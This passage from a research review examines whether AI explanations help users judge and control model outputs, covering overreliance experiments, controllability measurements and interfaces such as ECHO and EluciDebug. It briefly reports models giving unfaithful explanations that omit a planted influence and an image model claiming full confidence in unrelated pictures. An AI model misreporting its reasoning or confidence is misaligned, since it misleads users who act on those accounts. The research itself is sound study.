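The thresholds below are calculated from these averages and don't appear in Kim's paper. Compared with a bare answer, an explanation gains 11.0 points when the model is right and loses 4.6 when it is wrong. If *p* is the proportion of the time the model is right, the explanation is better overall when 11.0*p* is greater than 4.6(1 − *p*), or when the model is right more than about 29 per cent of the time. Compared with sources alone, an explanation gains 4.8 points and loses 14.6, so the model has to be right more than about 75 per cent of the time. Showing sources with an explanation was better than showing only an explanation, whether the model was right or wrong, so these averages give no reason to leave out the sources.

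The thresholds are rough because each average comes from 308 answers. Chance could easily move the 4.8-point advantage by three or four points either way, which would put the 75 per cent threshold anywhere from about 64 to over 90 per cent.

The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If following wrong advice about a drug does ten times as much harm as ignoring right advice, an explanation is better than an answer alone only if the model is right more than about 81 per cent of the time. It is better than sources alone only if the model is right more than about 97 per cent of the time.

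Kim's results may not apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and participants accepted 78.2 per cent of the bare answers that were wrong but only 67.2 per cent of those that were right. This is why the figures in the table's last column are so low. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, people who always agreed with it would score 90, not 74. Someone who knows the subject might be much better at spotting mistakes. The responses also came from a 2024 model, and a newer model may make fewer mistakes that are harder to notice. Participants saw a single response and couldn't continue the conversation. The three links per answer led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which chatbot users can't always count on.

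### Earlier experiments with explanations

People accepted empty reasons from each other before chatbots began to offer them. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues described in 1978, someone asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the person asking had five pages, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent if told "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine. The empty reason stopped working when the person had 20 pages, so people seem to have paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait.

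In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested explanations without any real content in a prototype that gave nutrition advice. People who saw these explanations reported about as much trust as people who saw genuine ones. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Much stronger evidence comes from experiments with about 3,800 participants, published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. A model estimated the prices of apartments in New York, and some participants could see the formula it used. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but no better at following them when that would have helped. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The formula was a complete and faithful explanation,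 so even a faithful explanation can make mistakes harder to notice.

In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who classified reviews as positive or negative and answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it. Adding explanations did not improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim's results show that the same thing can happen with fluent text from a chatbot.

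### The cost of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking, so overreliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. When the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

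By this reasoning, it can be sensible not to check. Suppose the woman thinks that the chatbot's drug advice is wrong once in 50 times and that checking takes ten minutes. On average, she would spend more than eight hours checking to find one mistake. A link that opened a drug leaflet at the right paragraph might reduce this to 50 minutes. As models make fewer mistakes, each check is less likely to find one, so checking has to become quicker for people to keep doing it.

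Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. A route drawn through a maze lets someone check the AI's choice of exit at a glance. A list of the words that influenced a classifier doesn't let someone check its label, because a word can influence a wrong label as easily as a right one.

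Some smaller studies fit this proposal. *ReTrace* (2025) compared three ways of displaying a model's reasoning, and participants correctly judged 16 or 17 out of 18 answers with each. The researchers attributed this to the questions being easy to verify. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that explanations did not significantly change people's trust in a language model that made plans, and suggests that people cared mainly about whether the plans were correct.

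In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues describe a workshop in which 13 IT support agents and managers assessed ChatGPT's answers to technical problems. They tried the suggested steps and found several mistakes. The researchers' prototype displays a confidence score based on how closely the retrieved text resembles the question. Users can read this score faster than they can test a solution, but text can closely match a question and still contain the wrong answer.

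Under Fok and Weld's proposal, an explanation can improve reliance without being faithful. If a drug leaflet warns against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, the woman can confirm the model's advice however the model arrived at it. This works only if the answer can be checked against something. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that showing sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation for factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources for subjective ones. The tenant whose landlord consulted a chatbot also had nowhere to look up the right assessment of her application.

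### Newer experiments

Warren and colleagues made checking easier than it was in Kim's experiment. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened on the same page. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

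They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Sixty-four per cent opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Kim's participants had to commit to an answer, while Warren's could put off the decision, so the rates of overreliance aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that explanations are less likely to mislead people who have the evidence in front of them.

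The explanations reduced how much evidence people read. In the control group, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with explanations. Some participants also judged the evidence poorly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and these participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied users who can't easily check an answer. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The answers came from a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, and half of them were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw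 one kind of explanation: R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The gap in the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
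| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast between the explanations than their figures support. They conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuaded people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between those two acceptance rates was as wide as with the two-sided explanation. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgements, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

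People did accept wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, so it is worth testing on more people. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had tried a similar approach to fact-checking, explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better with these explanations than with search results.

Park and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short scenario, a verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the chain of reasoning behind the verdict. In most cases the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69 per cent of participants who saw a contradiction said yes, as did 66 per cent of those who saw an invented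 detail, but only 39 per cent of those who saw reasoning with a missing step. About 16 per cent reported an error in sound reasoning. Trust was only slightly lower when a step was missing, at 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for sound reasoning.

This is a problem for partial explanations. Readers are probably even less likely to notice an unmentioned cause than a gap in an argument, because the argument can seem complete without the cause.

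Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made participants less likely to notice errors, but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the model. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates improved when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence.

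None of these experiments tested the latest models. Warren's group used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Palod's used DeepSeek R1, and Park's generated its reasoning with GPT-4V.

### Can users benefit from faithfulness?

Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. To measure this harm, researchers would have to vary how faithful an explanation is while keeping it equally convincing. None of Kim, Warren, Palod and Park did this. Even Park's experiment varied whether the reasoning was sound, not whether it was faithful.

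In a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, people who saw each response by itself found it just as trustworthy with an unfaithful explanation as with a genuine one, according to Palod and colleagues. This is to be expected, because readers can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

Palod's participants also said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 56.5 per cent of the time for the full reasoning. The full reasoning at least came from the model that gave the answer, whereas the researchers had a different model, DeepSeek V3, write the arguments afterwards. Reinhard and colleagues cite a related finding by Pafla and colleagues, whose participants found highlighting more helpful if it came from people than from a machine.

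A faithful explanation could still help users through its content, for example by revealing a hidden instruction like the one about elderly people and painkillers. Researchers could test this by planting such an instruction in a chatbot's prompt. Half the participants would get an explanation that mentioned it, and the rest would get an equally fluent one that didn't. If fewer people in the first group followed the chatbot's incorrect warnings, while both groups followed its correct ones equally often, the faithful explanation would have improved their reliance.

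### Showing users the model's internals

A few researchers have begun to show information from inside a model to people without technical training. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this for people writing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The researchers had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or detached. They subtracted the average activations for the detached answers from those for the compassionate ones to get a direction for empathy. The interface then measured how far the activations at the end of a user's own instructions pointed in that direction. It showed this score in a circular chart, with scores for traits such as flattery and toxicity, before the user began to chat.

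Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The researchers compared these judgements with scores based on the chatbot's activations, and those scores only predict behaviour, so the participants may still have been right about how the chatbot would act. People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot significantly more than people with an ordinary interface, but they didn't revise their instructions any differently. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) extends the approach to changes in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation, and claims that people's expectations became more accurate.

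*PatchLens* (2026) gives non-experts two research tools in a web browser. One displays the word the model would output if it stopped at a given layer, and the other copies activations from one run into another to show what changes. In a study of 61 people, the researchers compared it with an existing teaching tool and detected no difference in what users learned. They claim neither that PatchLens is better nor that the two are equally good. The study measured knowledge of how models work, which may or may not help someone decide whether to believe an answer.

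The increase in trust that Karny and colleagues found is hard to interpret for the same reason as Eiband's results. Their comparison group saw no chart, so the extra trust could have come from the information in the chart or from the sight of an impressive diagram. A third group shown a chart of random scores would have helped to separate these two causes.

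## What it means for a user to control the output

Karny's participants did not revise their instructions differently when they saw a chart of their chatbot's traits. Even good revisions might not have given them the chatbot they wanted, because a user's control also depends on how the model responds to instructions and on what else is in the prompt.

### Reachability, controllability and calibration

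*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Apple researchers, takes its definitions from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to analyse systems such as robots. It treats a conversation as a series of states. The starting prompt is the first state, everything the user then types is an input, and each reply is a new state. A program measures some property of the reply, such as its length or formality.

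A result is reachable from a starting prompt if some input or series of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of results if every result in the range is reachable from every starting prompt. It is calibrated if the result matches what the user asked for.

Suppose a chatbot can write a casual, neutral or formal letter in a new conversation, so all three styles are reachable. But if the conversation already contains a legal complaint, nothing the user types will produce a casual letter. The chatbot is therefore controllable only for neutral and formal letters. A second chatbot can produce all three styles from either starting point, but the word "casual" produces a formal letter, "formal" a neutral one and "neutral" a casual one. This chatbot is fully controllable, and a user who works out the pattern can get any of the three letters, but it is badly calibrated.

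The starting prompt matters because users seldom choose all of it. The woman who asked about ibuprofen may be typing below a hidden instruction from the company. She might be able to get an answer that takes account of her father's kidney tests from one company's service but not from another's, even if both use the same model.

### How to estimate what is controllable

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the controllable results by sampling. They first divide the possible measurements into a limited number of results, such as ten when formality is scored from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1. They then draw a random input, such as a request for a certain level of formality, run the conversation and record the result. After enough draws, they use the recorded results to estimate what is reachable from that starting prompt. They repeat this from many starting prompts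 and keep only the results that occurred from all of them.

The number of samples needed from each starting prompt is

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of possible results, *p* is the smallest probability that the researchers care about, and *δ* is the risk they accept of missing something. If a result occurs with probability *p* or more, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *m* samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of missing at least one of *N* such results is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this to no more than *δ* and solving for *m* gives the second term. The first term is there because fewer than *N* samples can't cover *N* results.

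For ten results, with *p* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, log(0.005) / log(0.9) is about 50.3, so the researchers would need 51 samples. The formula is cautious because it uses no information about the model. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the formula gave 104 samples at *p* = 0.05, but about 40 were enough.

A second formula gives the number of starting prompts. Cheng and colleagues counted a result as controllable if it could be reached from at least 90 per cent of them. With the settings for their formality test, the two formulas require about 60 starting prompts and 200 samples from each, or some 12,000 conversations.

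A result is reachable by definition if any input leads to it, but to count as reachable in the test, it has to turn up reasonably often when inputs come from the researchers' template. A casual letter that only one ingenious wording can produce would probably count as unreachable. This is sensible for ordinary users, who won't find that wording either. It is less reassuring for a company trying to show that a harmful output is unreachable, because a determined user may look for rare wordings. The company would need about 5,300 samples from each starting prompt to be equally sure of catching a result that occurs once in 1,000 draws.

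### Results for small models

In the formality test, Cheng and colleagues had three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters write very short stories at requested levels of formality. After each miss, the model received automated feedback on whether its text was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured scores. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. When the first request included five examples with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

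Despite the feedback, the models often overshot the target. In one conversation that went well, the target was 25.65 per cent formality. Qwen3-4B first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24. When the target was 96.31, it kept writing near-copies of one sentence that asked the reader to "kindly proceed to the designated location". They all scored about 99.6, which was within the tolerance, but the feedback had no useful effect.

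Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did better with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples, while SmolLM3-3B did better with the feedback. Examples may help partly by showing the model what the numbers mean, since few people would guess that "She bought the book, then she went to the beach" is 75 per cent formal.

That might also explain why a larger model did poorly without examples. Qwen3-14B missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for text of random formality. Qwen3-4B with five examples had a median error of 0.09. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other a median, and because the paper lists the larger model's number of turns as five in one place and one in another. Within the Qwen3 family, controllability increased with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters.

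A model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. When given examples, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable for formality and for producing even or odd numbers. But when asked to write a sentence with a given average word length, it covered only 7 per cent of the range and often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of that range but wasn't fully controllable for even and odd numbers. SmolLM3-3B was not controllable for even and odd numbers either. It usually gave the right kind of number, but from some starting prompts it could not produce one of the two kinds, a failure that a high average score can hide.

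The image models received prompts such as "White background. 7 cars", which asked for 0 to 20 objects of one of 80 kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, compared with about 7 for random numbers. The correlation between the number requested and the number it drew was above 0.9, so asking for more objects reliably produced more, though seldom the right number. All the models were worse at placing an object in a named corner, and tended to put it in the centre.

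According to the paper's main text, image saturation (the intensity of the colours) was not controllable. In its detailed results, however, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced every level of saturation, but the correlation with the requested level was below 0.1. By the paper's definitions, these two models were controllable but not calibrated. Such control is of little use to someone who wants muted colours but doesn't know which number to request.

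These findings apply to small models and deliberately simple tasks. The guarantees cover only the inputs, starting prompts and measurement that the researchers chose, so a new template or a different formality scorer would need new samples. The formality test used conversation openings unrelated to formality as starting prompts, and an opening that conflicts with the request would probably make control harder. Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so their method can show that a result is unreachable but not why.

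### Commercial models

Studies of commercial models have mostly measured calibration and have not estimated which outputs can be reached from many starting prompts. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash could write passages at five requested levels of reading difficulty. Software scored each passage with four standard readability formulas and averaged the results. With a single prompt, the models hit the requested level in only 21.1 to 31.6 per cent of cases. These are their companies' cheaper models, but they are far more capable than those Cheng and colleagues tested.

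Changing one property of a text may also change others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured four properties of rewritten texts: reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. On a scale from 0 (no side effects) to 1 (all of the change was in unrequested directions), this model, the best in its family, had a median of 0.72. Larger and newer models, including GPT-4.1, came closer to the requested amount of change but had side effects nearly as large.

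Side effects matter most when a request goes against the usual pattern. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.40 when asked to make a text harder and more formal, or easier and less formal, but 0.54 when asked for the opposite combinations, such as harder but less formal. A test that measured only formality would miss this. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports similar trouble in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the largest model's score for control over a property fell from 0.64 to 0.39 when the prompt also fixed the level of a second property.

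The newest image generators still miss many requests. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested frontier models on deliberately difficult prompts, and the best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 under strict marking. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, but 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. The image model could evidently produce many requested pictures that it did not produce from the original prompts. Part of the gain may have come from the language model solving the problems itself, since scores rose a lot on prompts that required working something out and very little on spatial ones. Rewriting by a weaker language model made almost no difference.

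Counting also remains difficult. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial systems for images of up to 100 objects. For requests of 1 to 25 objects of one kind, the best system scored below 0.75, which corresponds to being off by at least a quarter. For 76 to 100 objects, no system scored above 0.16, although human counters often disagreed about such crowded pictures. Some of the images are also old, including OpenAI's, which came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025.

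Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects merge when they land in the same place. If *n* objects fall at random into *M* places, the expected number lost is roughly *n*(*n* − 1) / 2*M* while the picture is fairly empty. With 100 places, 10 objects lose about 0.45 and 20 lose about 1.9, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss. An orderly layout should therefore help, and prompts that asked for a grid scored higher than prompts that asked for a scene or a random arrangement. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen-Image, which produced the requested number of objects in 37 per cent of pictures that formed a complete grid and 13 per cent of the others. Neither result proves that merging is the cause, but asking for rows and columns takes a user almost no effort.

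### When people do the prompting

In most of these tests, software wrote the prompts from templates. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested whether people could find the right prompt for a result the model was known to be able to produce. They showed each participant a picture generated by one of ten image models and allowed five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. Other people said they would be dissatisfied with 60 per cent of the attempts.

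Practice helped little, since the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A language model that rewrote the first prompt the same number of times, without seeing the goal or any of the pictures, achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people did, so much of what looked like learning may have been luck. The participants' descriptions were not the main problem either, since in 54 per cent of cases the judges thought the first prompt described the goal better than it described the picture it had produced.

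People did better when they could choose between pictures instead of describing what they wanted. In a second experiment with 500 participants, some rewrote their prompts while others chose between variations of the current picture. When the researchers had trained the software to suggest useful variations, the last picture was better than the first in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for rewriting, and the average improvement was more than twice as large. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the second's, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was already dated at the time, but the problem of putting a picture into words doesn't depend on the model.

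### Comparing the means of control

Anyone can write a prompt and ask for anything, but the evidence suggests that prompting controls the direction of a change better than its size. Other methods are more precise, but most require more work or more access to the model.

| Means | Who can use it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Anyone | Often the right direction, less often the right amount |
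| Examples | Anyone who can find or write some | Can be much better than prompting alone, depending on the model |
| Feedback | Anyone, though a measured score usually requires software | May overshoot; over 90 per cent success with software that rejects bad edits |
| Editing by hand | Anyone, for text; images take skill | Exact for the parts changed |
| Choosing among outputs | Anyone willing to generate several | No better than the best output on offer |
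| Sliders | Users of software built for the purpose | Better than prompting in one small study |
| Fine-tuning | Developers with training data and computing power | Large gains on the trained properties, with side effects |
| Steering | Developers who can alter activations | Adjustable in strength, with uneven results |

Feedback works much better when something other than the model checks the result. Zhou and colleagues built a system that measures a passage's difficulty and prompts the model to change only some words or sentences. It discards the edit if the text is no closer to the target or has lost too many of the original names, numbers and keywords. The passages reached the requested level in 92.5 to 98.8 per cent of runs, with DeepSeek V3.2 in place of Gemini. The models in Cheng's experiment also received exact scores, but nothing stopped them from replacing a good attempt with a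 worse one. Zhou's system uses the same formulas to guide and check its edits, so a passage at the right level may still be too hard for a child. It also cannot detect altered facts, only missing ones.

A model's check of its own output is a poor substitute for the user's. Nano Banana Pro compares its pictures with the prompt, but according to *Banana100* (2026), it usually reports full confidence even when the picture is unrelated to the prompt.

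A user who asks a model to change one word in a letter can't be sure that it will leave the rest alone, as she could be if she made the change herself. The same is true of images. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) describes attempts to repair damaged images with 12 prompts. The model still occasionally added objects or distorted shapes, and the paper concludes that prompts alone can't fully constrain it.

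Choosing among several outputs is simple but takes more work as the number of outputs grows. Chang and colleagues found that the best of four rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of rewrites reduced the error by at most 0.031. Their software measured the rewrites to pick the best one, whereas a user would have to read them all.

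Sliders offer finer adjustment without any training. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user can turn the word "funny" in her prompt into a slider. The software changes the model's next-token probabilities according to the slider's position. It also highlights the passages that each slider affected, which may help her decide what to adjust next. In a study with 12 participants, people came closer to the style they wanted with sliders than with prompting alone. The method works only if the software can alter the token probabilities, so a user can't add it to a service that returns only text.

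Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model to reduce its errors in reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the best of 128 rewrites from the model before fine-tuning. The original model had copied the text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which avoids side effects. The fine-tuned model no longer did this, and side effects remained at about their earlier level. A developer has to decide in advance which properties to train, so fine-tuning suits a company that always wants the same style better than a user who wants a different style each time.

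Steering requires a direction in the activations that corresponds to the property being controlled. A developer can make the change stronger or weaker without retraining the model, and could offer users a slider to adjust it. Steering is not necessarily precise, and attempts to change the rhyme in Claude's couplet often failed. Cheng's method can estimate which results steering could produce, but the published experiments tested only prompts, so they don't show whether steering would make formality or object counts easier to control.

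## How far explanation improves control

Of these means of control, only steering requires even a partial explanation of the model. But people tend to assume that a user who knows why she got an output can more easily get a better one.

1. To control an output, a user must know which change would alter it in the way she wants.
2. An explanation gives her this knowledge.
3. She has the means to make the change.
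4. Therefore explanation increases her control over the output.

Every premise has counterexamples, and they show when the conclusion holds.

### Control without explanation

Trial and error often works even when users don't know which change to make. In Vafa's second experiment, people who chose between variations of a picture came closer to their goal than those who rewrote prompts, although nobody explained why the variations differed. Choosing only required recognising a better picture. Chatbot users also learn by trial and error. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from 24 people who regularly turned to chatbots for emotional support. Seventeen described learning to shape the replies, for example by rewording prompts, adding background or giving feedback. One participant who felt misunderstood changed a prompt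 and reported in the next diary entry that the replies had improved.

An explanation can still save many attempts. Suppose one of the ten phrases in a prompt makes a letter too formal. A user who deletes the phrases one at a time would find it after 5.5 attempts on average. If either of two phrases is enough to make the letter too formal, she has to delete both, and there are 45 possible pairs. Trying the pairs in turn would take 23 attempts on average, or more if she repeats each one to allow for random sampling. An explanation that correctly identified the two phrases would reduce this to one attempt.

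People can therefore control the output without knowing the right change in advance, but knowing it lets them do so in fewer attempts. This matters most to people who get few attempts, such as the tenant whose landlord consults a chatbot once.

### Explanations that point to the wrong change

Suppose the chatbot attributes its warning about ibuprofen to kidney risk, and the woman responds by typing in her father's kidney results, which are normal. If the warning actually came from a hidden instruction about elderly people, it may stay the same. The explanation has led her to make the wrong change, and she may also conclude that her father's results are worse than they look.

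This could easily happen with real models. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a planted expert opinion strongly affected the models' answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. A user who relied on those explanations would dispute the stated reasons and leave the expert's opinion in the prompt. The experiment didn't include users, so it doesn't show how often people would make this mistake.

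Even a true explanation may not show a user what to change. For example, an engineer may know that a model's features for pre-eclampsia led it to ask about a patient's eyesight, without knowing which words in the prompt would lead to a different question. Counterfactual explanations best support the argument that explanation improves control, because they specify a change that would alter the output.

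### Explanations the user can't act on

If the company published the hidden instruction, the woman would know which change might remove the warning, but only the company could make that change. She could ask the chatbot to ignore the instruction, but this might not work. Even without more control over the chatbot, she would have more control over her decision about ibuprofen, because she could give the warning less weight and ask a pharmacist instead.

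People may also know what they want changed but have no suitable way to change it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, interviewed ten people who often make presentations with AI tools. A doctoral student had repeatedly asked one tool to move a chart up and shrink the title. Each time, it redid the whole slide, including the parts the student liked. After the sixth prompt, the student gave up and moved the chart by hand. A better explanation of the first slide would not have helped much, because the tool offered no way to edit one element without changing the others.

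### Explanatory debugging

The best evidence for the argument comes from a simple classifier that met all three premises. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It predicts the folder from the words in the message and the number of messages already in each folder. For each word, the user sees two bars showing its importance to each folder. She can add words, remove them or drag the bars up and down.

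Dragging a bar changes the model directly. EluciDebug estimates how common a word is in a folder with the formula

Pr(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in messages the user has put in that folder, *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums cover all the words on the list. Suppose the list has ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "playoff" occurs twice. The estimate for "playoff" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40), or 0.06. If the user drags the bar for "playoff" until its *p* is 11, the estimate becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 40), or about 0.22. The display explains the model accurately because it shows the numbers the model uses, and it also lets the user change them.

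Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little programming experience 30 minutes to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. It started with five sorted messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls and could correct it only by putting messages in the right folder. The F1 score in the table measures the classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1.

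| Average result | Sorting messages only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted | 182 | 47 |
| Rise in F1 per action (percentage points) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Final F1 with the program's short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 with every word in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the program works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Participants who received explanations understood the program better and trained a more accurate classifier while sorting far fewer messages. Those who understood the program better also tended to have more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28.

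The result reversed when the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the sorted messages. The group without explanations did better because it had sorted almost four times as many messages. The word controls seem to have discouraged people from sorting. Three people with the controls sorted none, while everyone in the other group sorted at least 56 messages. The explanations had drawn attention to changes that worked well with a short word list and away from sorting, which was tedious but would have worked better with a long one. When the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, though, the group without explanations was never ahead.

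Because participants received the explanations and the word controls together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A third group with word controls but no explanation of individual predictions would have helped separate their effects. Kulesza and colleagues expect that explanations would frustrate people who could see what was wrong but had no way to correct it.

They also recommend that explanations be true and complete without overwhelming the user. This is feasible for a classifier that starts with ten words, but no explanation of a language model could be both complete and readable.

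### Approving each change

Software for generative models can explain what it is about to do. Fu's interviewees complained that they didn't know which part of a prompt affected which part of the output. They wanted to see the planned changes and intervene before the software made them, but did not ask for a full account of the model.

Fu and colleagues designed ECHO, a slide editor, around this request. The user clicks on an element, such as a title, and types an instruction, such as "Move this above the image". A language model returns a list of operations with a short explanation. The user can confirm, reject or amend this plan, and the slide doesn't change until she confirms. Ordinary software then saves a copy, so that she can undo the changes, and carries out the operations.

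The explanation in words is a self-explanation and, like other self-explanations, may not give the real reason for the plan. The list of operations is more dependable, because the software carries out exactly what is on it. The list also matters more for control, since the user can compare it with what she wanted without knowing why the model proposed it. She does need to check it, because in a test with 20 instructions the models chose the right element between 55 and 85 per cent of the time.

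In the user study, 14 people prepared a five-slide academic presentation twice, once with ECHO and once with PowerPoint and ChatGPT side by side. With ECHO, they took 13.2 minutes on average instead of 17.8, and rated their workload at 65.4 out of 100 instead of 82.6. They gave more instructions (11.4 instead of 8.2) but shorter ones (12 words on average instead of 35), which suggests that they made smaller, more specific edits.

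Some of the paper's statistics are doubtful. It reports a significance level below 0.001 for the fall in workload, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to about 0.05 with 14 people. It also reports that users confirmed 81.3 per cent of plans and rejected 24.1 per cent, which can't both be shares of the same set of plans.

A bigger problem is that ECHO differed from the other set-up in many ways. Participants attributed the time they saved largely to its style templates, which have nothing to do with explanation. The user study also didn't assess the finished slides, so people may have worked faster without getting closer to the presentation they wanted. To isolate the effect of the plan, researchers would need to compare ECHO with a version that makes the same edits without showing the plan first.

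### Steering through features or asking in words

A developer who knows which feature represents a concept should be able to strengthen that feature and get more of the concept in the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ones on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of the four layers tested.

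A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

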